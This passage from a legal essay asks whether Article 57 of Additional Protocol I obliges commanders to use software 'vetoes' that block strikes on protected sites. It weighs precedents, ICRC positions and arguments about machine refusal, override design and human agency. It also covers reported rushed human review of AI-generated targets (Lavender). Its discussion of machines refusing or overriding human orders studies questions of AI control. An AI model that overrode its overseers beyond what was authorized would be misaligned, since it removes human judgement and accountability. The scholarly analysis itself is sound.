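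Technology has weakened some of these objections. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, works through cloud. Schmitt put its price at about $20,000 and thought it would make precision bombing affordable for many air forces. Other objections don't depend on the state of technology. The International Law Association's study group points out that a 1,000-pound guided bomb may destroy more of a street than a 250-pound unguided one.

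One of Lucas's examples is less convincing. He describes soldiers gathered in a city park ringed by houses, and argues that an attacker may saturate the park with unguided bombs because guided ones suit individual targets better. He accepts that some bombs may hit the houses at either end of the bombing run. But Markham and Schmitt, who also oppose a blanket rule, say that an attacker able to strike separate military targets in a populated area one by one must do so. Having guided weapons would therefore change what the law allows in the park, unless the soldiers there form a single target.

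Lucas's argument from scarcity is better. In his example, a commander has one guided bomb left and must destroy two very valuable targets. Target A is heavily defended but far from any civilians, while target B is lightly defended and has many civilians around it. Using the guided bomb on B would spare the most civilians, but a pilot would then have to attack A with unguided bombs, and the commander might lose the pilot and fail to destroy the target. Lucas concludes that the commander may use the guided bomb on A. He may be right, although the unguided strike on B would still have to pass the proportionality test, and the commander would have to consider whether that strike could wait for resupply.

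Markham and Schmitt make the same argument. In their example, which is much like Grimal and Pollard's two grenades, a commander saves guided weapons for later fighting in a city. They dismiss the idea of a general duty to use such weapons as simply wrong, because the decision is "always fully contextual".

### What both sides accept

Even the sceptics accept that the law sometimes requires an attacker to use a guided weapon. Lucas thinks it may do so, depending on the facts of the attack. The International Law Association's study group says that using a guided weapon "is compulsory" if it would reduce civilian casualties compared with the alternatives and is feasible, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. The group applies this rule to every means and method of warfare, including drones, cyber-attacks and future autonomous weapons. It adds that if a guided weapon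 is the only way to carry out an operation without an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack, the attacker must use it or call off the operation.

If a more precise weapon is available and using it has no important disadvantage, the attacker must use it in that attack. The disputes are about whether there is also a standing duty to use such weapons, such as a rule for all populated areas, or any duty to buy or develop better ones. The study group rejects both duties, and so do Markham and Schmitt, who write that in the law of war the battlefield is "come as you are".

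This agreement is somewhat narrower than the number of documents suggests, because Michael Schmitt worked on several of them. He wrote the 2005 article, co-wrote the 2013 one, and belonged to the working group that drafted the study group's chapter on precautions. He also helped draft the 2009 manual on air and missile warfare from which the group took its position on guided weapons. But most of the group's other 25 members had no obvious reason to defer to him, and Lucas reached a similar view independently.

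The meaning of "costs nothing that matters" is less settled. Under the 2015 American manual, financial cost matters. The study group, following a passage in Schmitt's 2005 article, says that once a force has bought equipment and supplied it to troops in the field, the troops must use it if it is available, makes good military sense and will reduce harm to civilians. A commander may save a weapon because few are left, but not because it was expensive. This seems the better view, because otherwise a force could excuse almost any omission by citing its budget, and outsiders could not easily check the claim.

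### How far a veto resembles a guided bomb

Checking a target does not use up the software, but it requires scarce resources: a drone overhead, recent footage, an up-to-date list of hospitals, a working data link, and someone with time to deal with a blocked strike.

Suppose that one drone can film either the suspected arms store or a road where trucks that may be carrying refugees are gathering. If the commander sends it to the road, the check has no recent footage of the building. A shortage of sensors is more often a reason to delay a strike than to skip the check, even though Lucas's reasoning might seem to excuse skipping it. Unlike a used bomb, the drone will be available again in an hour.

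Surveillance is a closer comparison to a machine veto than bombs are. Like Quéguiner, the International Law Association's study group interprets the duty to verify targets as requiring full use of the available tools. The group accepts much the same reasons for not using a drone as Schmitt and Thurnher do, and adds that a drone might cost the force surprise or give commanders so much information that they lose the initiative. A veto in planning software that uses footage the force already has puts no aircraft at risk and is unlikely to alert the enemy. Information overload is a more serious worry, especially if the veto raises dozens of false warnings a day.

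A veto also tests whether planners chose the right place to bomb, which precision guidance does not do. During the war in Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed Red Cross warehouses. Markham and Schmitt note that the weapons landed exactly where the crews had aimed them and that the targeting process had failed. NATO made a similar mistake in 1999 when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing that the building housed a legitimate target. Better guidance would not have prevented these strikes, but a check against a current list of embassies and aid warehouses might have.

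The debate over guided weapons was mostly about the duty to choose means and methods that reduce incidental harm, but a check for clinics belongs mainly under the duty to verify. This difference favours the advocates of a veto. Markham and Schmitt oppose a blanket rule, but they take a strict view of verification. They say an attack is unlawful if it is made without a surveillance tool that a reasonable person fighting in the same circumstances would consider both feasible and helpful in identifying the target. That test, as written, would cover a good veto.

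Guided bombs and machine vetoes also differ in ways that support leaving the choice to commanders. A guided bomb usually helps the attacker as well as civilians, while a veto can only obstruct an attack. The study group would reply that commanders have a strong interest in not wasting bombs on buildings that turn out to be clinics. A correct veto does help the attacker in this way, but a mistaken one doesn't, and it may spare a rocket crew that fires that night.

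Under the argument that Article 57 prescribes care and not equipment, commanders may also choose between methods. If three analysts looking at the same footage would find as many clinics as the program does, the commander may use the analysts. An advocate of the veto therefore has to show that it improves on the best practical alternative or adds something to it, not just that it is better than no check at all.

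### Three cases

How much a delay matters depends on the target. American targeting doctrine, as Schmitt summarises it, distinguishes planned targets from immediate ones. Staff know about planned targets in advance and can schedule attacks on them, while immediate targets arise too late for the normal planning cycle. Some targets of both kinds are time-sensitive, because they are about to endanger friendly forces or may soon disappear.

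Suppose first that the staff have scheduled the strike on the clinic for the late afternoon. The footage arrived that morning, and the software is already on their computers. On the considerations listed in the American manual, the check would take five minutes of an officer's time and could save everyone in the building, without affecting the mission, putting any soldier at greater risk, or ruling out any other course of action. The argument for leaving the choice to commanders therefore gives this commander no reason to skip the check, unless analysts have already examined the footage just as well. In principle, failing to look would be a breach even if the building turned out to contain only rockets, because the duty concerns conduct rather than outcome.

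The commander would have a better excuse if the rockets were about to be moved. If a lorry arrived at noon to collect them, a scheduled target might become time-sensitive. A check that requires sending a drone and takes an hour might then be too slow, but there would probably still be time for a five-minute check.

Now suppose that someone in the building is firing at a patrol, which is pinned down in the street and has asked for an air strike. Risk to troops is a standard factor in judging feasibility, although the International Law Association's study group insists it does not automatically outweigh humanitarian considerations. The patrol may also be able to verify things that a distant headquarters can't. The British manual gives the example of a tank commander who has enemy armour in his sights and can identify the target more easily than an officer drawing up a list from far away. Here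 the soldiers can see which windows the shots are coming from, but perhaps not whether there are patients behind the others.

If the check takes four minutes, the commander may well be entitled to go without it. But if it runs in two seconds on the aircraft's camera while the crew line up the attack, lack of time no longer justifies skipping it. The remaining risk is a false block, which is far more serious than in the first case because a locked bomb release could get the patrol killed. Article 57 might therefore require the crew to have an advisory alert while leaving the commander free to switch off the lock. A crew that sees the alert, looks again and recognises an unlawful target must still suspend the attack, since the word "feasible" does not qualify that duty.

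In the third case, the force never bought the software, and it can't be faulted for that because there is no duty to acquire technology. Markham and Schmitt say that states need not "acquire or field" precision capabilities, so on their view even a force that owns the check but hasn't issued it to its planners may not be in breach. This makes sense for a bomb, since issuing it takes lorries, storage and training, but it is less persuasive for a program that a technician could install in a few hours. The duty of constant care may still require the force to issue such a program, since the study group reads that duty as covering all activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat.

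The distinction between owning and not owning a technology may also matter less if the software is free. Galliott and Scholz want the code for their narrow veto to be open to everyone. A force that has drones, footage and computers but has not downloaded the program has technically not acquired it. But the best reasons against a duty to acquire weapons are presumably that they are expensive, take years to buy and are for governments to decide on. These reasons don't justify letting a planning staff ignore a free download, although the staff would still need time to test the program and secure it against tampering.

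A force that doesn't own a veto must still find out what it is about to bomb. The study group says that if a lack of resources or capacity prevents the attacker from ascertaining that the target is military, "the attack must not take place". Taken literally, this could stop a poorly equipped force from attacking the building on the basis of a week-old file. Markham and Schmitt would apply the usual test of what a reasonable attacker would do, and they regard a demand for near certainty as unrealistic in combat. Under either approach, though, a force with poor information will sometimes have to leave alone a target that a better-equipped force could lawfully strike.

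### Unequal burdens

If what is feasible depends on the tools available, a military's duty grows with its capability, which seems to penalize being well equipped. Two allies might each bomb a clinic because of the same error in a shared file. The ally that owned a machine veto and left it off would have broken the law, while the ally that had never bought one might not have.

When the Protocol was drafted, India stated that Article 57 would apply according to each party's capabilities, and that no party had to do anything beyond its means. Lucas notes that, by the same reasoning, a state that has more precise weapons must use them where they would reduce civilian harm and still accomplish the mission. Every state has the same duty to do what it feasibly can, but what that requires depends on its capabilities. A uniform technical standard would be worse. A standard low enough for every force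 to meet would let the best-equipped forces ignore tools they already have, and one high enough to bind those forces would stop many poorer states from defending themselves lawfully.

Schmitt explains that precision also lets better-equipped forces attack targets in cities that would otherwise be off limits because the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. It seems fair that a force whose technology lets it lawfully attack more targets should, in return, have to use that technology carefully.

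The public may already demand more of commanders than the law does. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike that their computer models predicted would kill or injure more than 30 civilians, though no law required this. Schmitt attributes the rule to an awareness that a force with such precise weapons would be judged harshly for harming civilians. He also writes that people increasingly assumed such a force must have failed to take precautions whenever it killed civilians, though he says the law had not gone that far. A force with a veto should expect the same suspicion, especially if its logs show that the veto was off.

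The objection is stronger for allies than for enemies, because allies often plan together. If one headquarters plans both strikes and has access to the veto, it is hard to see why it should check only the targets assigned to the ally that paid for the software, since Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks.

### Whether a duty would discourage safeguards

Waxman also worried, in discussing guided weapons, that if the law restricts how forces may use their best technology, they may have less reason to develop weapons that protect civilians better. Lucas repeats this concern. A government might similarly decide that a veto is a legal liability, because commanders who have one must explain every strike that went ahead without it, while those who don't need only do what they can with older tools.

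Guided bombs give some reason to doubt this. Human rights groups pressed for their use in cities from 1991, and lawyers openly discussed whether the law might come to require it, yet the share of American weapons that were guided rose sharply and other states kept buying them. But guided bombs also destroyed more targets with fewer aircraft. A veto offers a smaller military benefit, so the legal risk could matter more to states deciding whether to buy one.

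The worst incentive may be the one against testing. The duty to use a veto depends on evidence that it reduces civilian harm, so a force that never measures its own system's performance can keep saying that nobody knows whether it works. If it ran careful trials and published good results, it would lose its best excuse for not using the veto.

These problems are real, but they don't support leaving the choice to commanders. They arise from the duty, which both sides accept, to use a better tool if it is available and has no significant drawback. Relaxing the law to remove the disincentive would mean giving up that duty and letting a commander ignore a working check for no reason. The other way to remove it is to require states to acquire and test such checks, so that a government gains nothing by going without them. Neither the study group nor Markham and Schmitt think existing law does this,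 so it would probably take a new treaty or a decision by governments to bind themselves.

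## The argument that a machine veto takes compliance out of human hands

Both arguments so far depend on the assumption that a veto which spares civilians helps a force comply with Article 57. A third argument is that this assumption is false, even for a veto that never makes a mistake.

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay from the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, Holland Michel discusses what he calls "agentic refusal", in which a computerised system rejects or departs from an instruction to serve a higher goal. A chatbot does this when it declines to explain how to make mustard gas, and a weapon would do it by not striking a target with many civilians nearby. He grants that this looks uncontroversial. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons able to refuse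 would be less of a problem. He thinks people who call for failsafes and self-destruct features have also endorsed refusal, perhaps without realising it.

He objects that preventing people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to comply with it. Compliance, as he describes it, connects what a person intends with what the law requires. A machine that blocks the person's order cuts that connection, and the person loses the capacity "to specifically and deliberately follow the law rather than break it". He calls the outcome "some third thing", neither compliance nor noncompliance, though it may look exactly like compliance. He also thinks the problem grows as the machines improve, because the more explicitly designers orient a refusal system towards the law, the less agency its user has in legal matters.

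On this argument, a better veto takes compliance further out of human hands. A faulty bomb release that sticks at random will sometimes stop an unlawful strike, but the commander still has to work out which strikes are lawful. A perfect hard block removes only the unlawful options, so a commander could choose targets at random and never bomb a clinic.

### Mistakes and defiance

Holland Michel's account fits much less well when the blocked attack rests on a mistake. In the clinic case, the commander intends to bomb an arms store, and nobody on the staff has noticed the ambulances. The block stops the order, but it also prevents an attack on a clinic, which the commander never intended. It takes away little agency, because a commander who doesn't know the clinic is there cannot choose to spare it. The same is true of the crew of the *Vincennes*, who did not intend to shoot down an airliner.

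The objection applies better when an officer knows that the building is a working clinic and orders the strike anyway. Holland Michel is right that an officer stopped by a machine has not complied, and that a force should not count the blocked strike as evidence of good conduct. But the officer would not have complied without the machine either. The veto saves the patients and takes away only the officer's chance to reconsider.

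Most officers would presumably never knowingly bomb a clinic. A hard block doesn't make their restraint any less their own, just as a time lock on the vault doesn't make an honest bank clerk less honest. An officer who studies the footage, sees the stretchers and cancels the strike has complied with Article 57, even if the block would have stopped the strike a minute later. That changes if the officer stops studying the footage because they expect the block to catch any mistakes. So the threat to agency comes largely from how people respond to the veto, which a force can influence through training and design.

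### The judgements the Red Cross reserves for humans

The treaty text gives the objection some support. Paragraph 2(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which does not naturally describe software. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper, cites this phrase as an express reference to human decision-making. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law of war can operate only through what human beings decide and do.

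The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but it holds that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, including whether the target is a military objective. Humans must also judge whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on. In March 2026 the ICRC reissued the paper with a summary stating that humans cannot delegate decisions about lawfulness to "machine processes".

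In one of the paper's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking part in the fighting and loses protection from attack during the theft, while one who steals them to sell keeps that protection. A program looking at drone footage would struggle to detect the thief's purpose.

The paper covers autonomous weapons and expressly excludes decision-support systems, so it applies directly to a veto inside an autonomous missile but only by analogy to one in planning software. For the missile, it comes close to answering Holland Michel's question. It considers how far a user may rely on technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse, and concludes that having such features does not in itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. Instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own either, because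 the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues, which poses a problem for a hard block whose designers settled everything in advance.

The ICRC considers safety features in autonomous weapons valuable, and sometimes obligatory, but says they do not relieve the user of the duty to judge. It wants users to be able to monitor these weapons and deactivate them in time, and it wants any weapon that does not allow this to have an effective way of destroying or neutralising itself. It also says that the duty of precaution may sometimes require an attacker to choose a weapon that allows rapid deactivation over one that does not.

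To attack the building lawfully, somebody has to conclude that it is a military objective. A commander may call off the strike without reaching any legal conclusion, perhaps because of bad weather or a vague unease. A machine can therefore block a strike without taking over the judgement that the ICRC reserves for humans, unless the staff treat the absence of a block as legal clearance.

### The freedom to hold fire

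In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend human agency for a different reason. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law better than soldiers do, but still object to these weapons. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so a soldier may always hold fire. An autonomous weapon with no human in control would use force to the full extent the law allows, against every lawful target it found.

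Shany and Shereshevsky take an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. He was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom Orwell had to shoot or not, for any reason or none. They do not rest their case on compassion, since soldiers also feel anger and hatred. They think this freedom also matters to the people under attack, who can hope for a reprieve as long as a human makes the final choice.

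This is a good reason to worry about autonomous weapons, but not about vetoes. Orwell could still have lowered his rifle if it had been fitted with a veto. A veto can only withhold force, so a soldier remains free to hold fire, and the person in the sights has another chance of surviving. The veto does restrict the freedom to attack, but commanders never had the legal freedom to attack a working clinic.

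A false block does take away a lawful choice. Shany and Shereshevsky sometimes make the broader claim that what matters is "the mere ability to choose". By that standard, a hard block that stops a lawful strike also reduces human agency. If the building contains rockets aimed at a town, deciding to destroy them may be as humane as Orwell's decision not to shoot. But their legal argument gives this choice no special protection, because that argument depends on the law permitting force without requiring it. The danger to the town is instead one of the harms to weigh in deciding whether the veto is feasible.

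A veto might still weaken restraint indirectly. A check based on the law would not have blocked shooting the man with the trousers. If soldiers came to think of restraint as the machine's job, fewer of them might ask whether they should fire at a lawful target. There is little evidence either way. Shany and Shereshevsky describe mixed results from experiments on how people respond to military AI. In one, members of the public trusted highly trained humans more than highly trained AI, but trusted less-trained AI more than less-trained humans. In another, national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI, rather than human analysts, had analysed the intelligence. These experiments tested responses to information, not how a year of working with a veto affects a soldier's conscience.

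Adding a veto to an autonomous weapon does not answer Shany and Shereshevsky's objection to the weapon either. A missile that chooses its own targets but aborts when it detects a red cross still leaves nobody able to spare the running soldier. They concede that programming the missile to hold back in more cases than the law requires would weaken part of their argument, although they note that this mercy would be scripted in advance. They also concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of human choice.

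They are less strict about decision-support systems. In their view, the human retains agency if he or she has the formal ability to second-guess or override the system, even if he or she usually defers to it. An overridable block easily meets that standard.

### Whether Article 57 requires a human analyst

Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so a machine may do so if it can do it properly. He wants the standard to be the "best application possible" of the law, not the best one humanly possible. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself".

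Jensen still has to explain the words "those who plan or decide". He points to the conference that drafted the Protocol, where the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase might burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belonged to high command. According to the official commentary, a large majority preferred a single rule that would also cover low-ranking officers in close combat. The delegates were arguing about rank, and nothing in this exchange suggests that they chose the words to exclude machines.

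They probably also assumed that the planners would be people. Jensen's own argument relies on this. When critics say that nobody would be accountable for what an autonomous weapon does, he replies that Article 57 applies to the commanders who send it into battle, as well as the people who develop, review and approve it. On his reading, the duty still falls on people, though they are further removed from the decision to fire.

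He makes a stronger point with a scenario from Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting. A fighter pilot flies to a target that a planning cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. If compliance required each participant's own intentions to be linked to the law, such pilots would have been doing Holland Michel's "third thing" for decades. It seems more natural to say that the air force complied by dividing up the work. A veto can be part of that division. The people who install it intend to avoid bombing clinics, and the block carries out their intention even when the officer at the console has missed the ambulances.

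Jensen wrote that states had reached no consensus on how much human control the law requires. They have since moved somewhat closer to one. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025. Australia did not join them. British policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases show wide support for keeping humans involved, but they are too vague to specify what a human must do personally.

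This disagreement matters less for vetoes than it seems to. To justify replacing the commander with a machine, Jensen would have to show that the machine could complete the whole analysis, including proportionality, but a veto only has to catch some of the attacks that would fail it. Even if Jensen is right, someone must still do most of the analysis if the machine only recognises hospitals. If the ICRC is right, a human must make the legal judgement but can still use a machine that prevents some mistakes. Jensen also says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own systems, which comes close to requiring a veto in those weapons.

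### Other safeguards, and the people they protect

People accept many devices that stop them from doing wrong or dangerous things. Grimal and Pollard mention the aircraft's anti-stall system, but a speed limiter on a lorry is a closer comparison because it enforces a legal limit. Few people would conclude that limiters undermine traffic law, even though a driver who cannot exceed the motorway limit is not exactly obeying it. The driver still has to slow down outside a school, where a limiter set for motorways has no effect. Similarly, a hard block for a short list of protected objects takes over one small part of the commander's duty and leaves the rest to the commander.

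Human safeguards have the same effect. When a general cancels a colonel's strike, the colonel has been stopped but has not complied in Holland Michel's sense. But the colonel can ask why, point out a fact the general missed, and get an answer from someone responsible for the decision. A machine block alone offers none of this, so a force has to build these options into the procedure around the block.

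The patients in the clinic survive whether a machine blocks the attack or the commander calls it off. Holland Michel accepts that refusal may have the same practical consequences as deliberate compliance. Article 57's stated aim is to spare civilians, so it would be perverse to read it as forbidding a device that spares them just so that commanders can do it themselves. Human agency could still matter to civilians in the long run, because other people will die if officers who rely on blocks become worse at judging the attacks that the blocks don't cover.

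Researchers have begun to press governments on this wider concern. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, a set of notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) calls human agency an under-recognised dimension of human judgement and control. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) argues for "mindful human control", which treats the human mind as central to any lethal decision. Commanders can still benefit from a warning when their minds are central to the decision.

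### Which designs meet the objection

An advisory alert barely raises the problem, since the commander can still attack and now knows about the ambulances. If agency means being able to follow the law deliberately, the alert increases the commander's agency.

A hard block raises the problem most seriously, but the extent depends on what the block covers. In Galliott and Scholz's narrow design, humans still make the main choices, though they make them before the attack. A hard block that also assessed proportionality would be much harder to defend, because it would replace the commander's weighing of lives against military advantage with a machine's assessment, with no opportunity to challenge the result. This supports the narrower part of Holland Michel's claim, that users lose more agency as the machine makes more of the legal judgments.

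When an officer can override a machine's block, human control depends largely on what the officer sees. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen quotes, argue that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates it, without understanding why, is not exercising substantive human control. The same is true of a person who presses "cancel" because a red light has come on. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) bases responsible refusal by machines on justifications for refusing, ways to override the refusal, and careful tracking of security risks. Those risks matter because an enemy who gained access to the override could lift the blocks that protect civilians, or prevent officers from lifting false ones.

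In the clinic case, a good block would show the officer the frames with the ambulances and the crescent, next to the target file's old entry and its date. It would describe the problem as "possible medical unit" rather than "unlawful attack", a legal judgement that the ICRC reserves for humans. It would then return the decision to a named officer with the authority to cancel the strike, order another look, or proceed and record a reason. If the officer cancels, a human has seen the evidence and applied paragraph 2(b), so the "third thing" does not arise. Proceeding would also be a human decision.

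This works only if the officer has time to think. An officer with four seconds to respond to a flashing screen can formally choose, which might satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, but probably not Holland Michel. If the strike can wait, the aircraft can circle with its release locked while the officer looks at the footage. When there isn't time to wait, an alert leaves more of the decision to people than a lock that somebody must find time to open.

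## What tribunals and governments have treated as required

Courts have rarely had to decide whether an attacker took enough precautions, and no known ruling concerns an attacker's failure to use an automated check. The closest case concerns two bombing runs in 1998 that hit a residential neighbourhood several kilometres from their intended targets.

### The bombing of Mekele

On 5 June 1998, early in a two-year border war, Eritrea sent four aircraft, one after another, to attack the airport at Mekele in northern Ethiopia. The first strafed the airport. The second hit on or near the runway with cluster bombs, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. At about five o'clock the third dropped its cluster bombs on a school and the surrounding houses in the Ayder neighbourhood, and an hour later the fourth hit the same place. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians dead, 12 of them schoolchildren, and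 185 wounded.

In its *Partial Award* (2004), the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a five-member arbitral tribunal in The Hague, considered Ethiopia's claim that Eritrea had deliberately bombed a neighbourhood. Ethiopia argued that two aircraft could not have made the same error by chance. Eritrea admitted only one strike there and called it an accident. The Commission found that there had been two strikes but did not believe that Eritrea had intended either. It reasoned that Eritrea had few aircraft and every reason to use them against Ethiopia's stronger air force, and that it had nothing to gain from setting a precedent of bombing civilians.

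The Commission could not determine what had gone wrong. Each aircraft's computer was meant to release the bombs at the right moment, and someone might have loaded the same wrong data into both computers in the confusion of the day. The third pilot might have released too early or swerved to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke.

The Commission nevertheless held Eritrea liable under the standard in Article 57 for how it carried out the attacks. Two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which in the Commission's view showed "a lack of essential care". The Commission did not question the choice of the airport as a target or the choice of weapons. It also accepted that Eritrea, which had hardly any experienced pilots and ground crew, had to use some inexperienced ones, because the law does not require precautions that are "practically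 impossible".

Afterwards, the deputy commander of Eritrea's air force questioned only the third pilot, who said he had hit his target. Nobody questioned the fourth pilot or inspected either aircraft's computer, and the Commission saw no sign of changes to training or doctrine. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots. Because Eritrea held all the information about the cause and did not produce it, the Commission drew adverse inferences, counting the missing evidence against Eritrea.

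### How far the award reaches an unused check

The award gives advocates of a machine veto limited support because the Commission never named a precaution that Eritrea should have taken before the attack and did not. It inferred carelessness from the result, which is in tension with the rule against judging by hindsight, since careful crews also miss. Two wide misses in three runs are much better evidence of carelessness than a single miss would be, but they don't show which check was lacking. The failure to investigate can't have caused the deaths, though it may show how little the air force cared about errors.

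The mistake also differed from the one in the clinic case. Eritrea knew its intended target was an airport, so a veto in its planning software would not have blocked the strike. A lock in the firing chain that held the bombs until the aircraft was close to its programmed target might have helped, by preventing a bomb from being released too early or aimed at smoke. It would not have detected wrong coordinates in the computer unless it used a separate source of data or could recognise the school.

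If the commander in the clinic case goes ahead, the bomb hits the building the commander chose. The patients' government could not point to a wide miss as evidence of carelessness, so it would have to show what the attacker could have found out, which is difficult. The Commission demanded "clear and convincing evidence", and it dismissed complaints of unlawful shelling in several districts, partly because it did not know where the lawful targets had been.

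The award is useful here because a force with a veto will probably have a log of when the check ran and what it found, and a tribunal could treat a refusal to produce that log as the Commission treated the missing pilots. If the log showed that the check was available but switched off, the tribunal would have evidence of a specific omission, which was lacking in the Mekele case. It would still have to decide whether running the check was feasible. The Commission's leniency about inexperienced crews suggests that a tribunal would accept a real shortage of drones or staff as a reason for not running it, but that leniency does not support a force that had no reason.

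Elsewhere in the award, the Commission did name particular measures. It said that an army that laid a defensive minefield would have had to take reasonable precautions "such as fences or warning signs" where civilians were at risk of walking into it. Everyone knows what a fence does and roughly what it costs. A tribunal is unlikely to name an automated check as readily until such checks are nearly as familiar.

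A German case had the opposite outcome. In September 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. An informant had said that everyone around the tankers was an insurgent, and the colonel turned down the pilots' suggestion of a low pass to scatter the crowd. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim for compensation, holding mainly that German state liability law does not cover military operations abroad. It added that the colonel had not breached his duty, because he had used the reconnaissance available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were there.

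The low pass was more a way of warning people than of identifying them, so the court did not have to decide the legal consequences of an officer not using a source of information. Its reasoning would be hard to extend to an officer who had that morning's footage and a program to examine it. But the decision shows that a court may excuse a terrible mistake, and an omitted precaution, if the officer tried seriously to find out who was there.

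### What a customary duty would need

In the Mekele case, the Commission applied Article 57 as customary law. It treated most of the Protocol's provisions as custom, and neither country argued otherwise. The customary duty to take feasible precautions is therefore fairly well established. A requirement to use a machine veto would be a new and much more specific customary rule, and would need its own evidence.

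The International Court of Justice set out the usual test for customary international law in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969. A practice becomes binding custom only if states follow it extensively and almost uniformly, including the states whose interests it specially affects, and do so because they believe the law requires it. A practice they adopt out of habit, convenience or good policy does not count, however common it becomes.

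For vetoes, this would mean that most armed forces able to run such checks, including those that carry out the most air strikes, routinely let the checks stop attacks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any do, because armed forces publish little about their planning software. A practice that nobody can see does little to create a rule. Governments would also have to treat the practice as legally required. Good evidence of that would be a rule in a military manual that commanders "must" run the check, or a protest that another state broke the law by leaving its check off. The long dispute over guided bombs shows that even visible and widespread use may not be enough to create a rule.

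Practice can also matter without creating custom. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, how the parties apply a treaty helps to interpret it if it shows that they agree on its meaning. If states that have ratified the Protocol generally came to regard automated checks as part of verifying a target, that would strengthen the argument from the text of Article 57. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, so their objections would count for much less in interpreting it than in an argument about custom, where their recent wars and use of advanced weapons would add weight to their objections.

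### American and Israeli practice

The United States has often said that autonomy can protect civilians. Its Law of War Manual notes that autonomous functions can improve how forces apply the law, and gives as examples munitions that home in on their targets and munitions that deactivate or destroy themselves. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the American delegation developed the same point and urged states to encourage such technology. These statements help show that automated safeguards can work, but they present the safeguards as benefits and do not suggest that a commander who leaves one out has broken the law.

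The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm was more ambitious. In August 2022, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan that created a centre of expertise, placed specialists on the civilian environment in military commands, and called for steps against misidentifying targets. Those steps were meant to address confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see, which was also the failure in the clinic case. The plan relied mostly on people, so it was closer to adding a sceptical colleague than to adding a machine veto.

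The Pentagon began to wind the programme down in 2025 under Secretary Hegseth. Human Rights Watch reported that by 2026 he had abolished the specialist teams. A government that thought the law required these measures would have found it hard to drop them so openly. This is evidence against a customary duty to have such a programme, and stronger evidence against a duty to automate it.

The programme may still matter to the argument from Article 57. Because the Pentagon has used specialist review of targets, it would find it hard to say that such review was never practicable. It would have to argue that the review hindered military operations too much, and its own experience would be evidence on that question.

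The United States, one of the most influential states in this debate, bases its policy on autonomous weapons on a Defense Department directive issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In practice, the article explains, commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene, and override its functions when necessary. An advisory alert or an overridable block fits that policy easily, but the strongest form of veto, a hard block in a missile, fits it badly.

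The same article describes a contract dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon resisted, insisting on access for "any lawful use". The Pentagon would probably also treat a veto stricter than the law requires as a matter for its own policy.

The directive may change. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch based on a Washington Post report, President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, and the government had not published one by late September. Because a president can have the directive rewritten that quickly, it is weak evidence of what the United States believes the law requires.

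Israel's military says that its AI systems help only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of preparing a target, and that other staff then corroborate the information and legal advisers review the proposed attack. A commander is supposed to look at the underlying sensor data, the dates of the images and any intercepted communications before applying professional judgement.

Reports from the war in Gaza describe a much less thorough procedure. According to the Lieber Institute article, a system called Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the war, and operators often spent only twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, despite a reported error rate of 10%. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the careful procedure existed on paper but was cut short in practice because there were so many targets.

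In both accounts people check a machine's suggestions, whereas with a veto the machine would check people's decisions. Israel's description is good evidence that it accepts that somebody needs to verify targets, but it doesn't cover letting software block an attack. The reports do strengthen the practical case for a veto, because an officer with twenty seconds can't compare a file with new footage, and a program perhaps can. They also show the limits of a block that can be overridden, since the same officer might lift it immediately.

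### What governments said in Geneva

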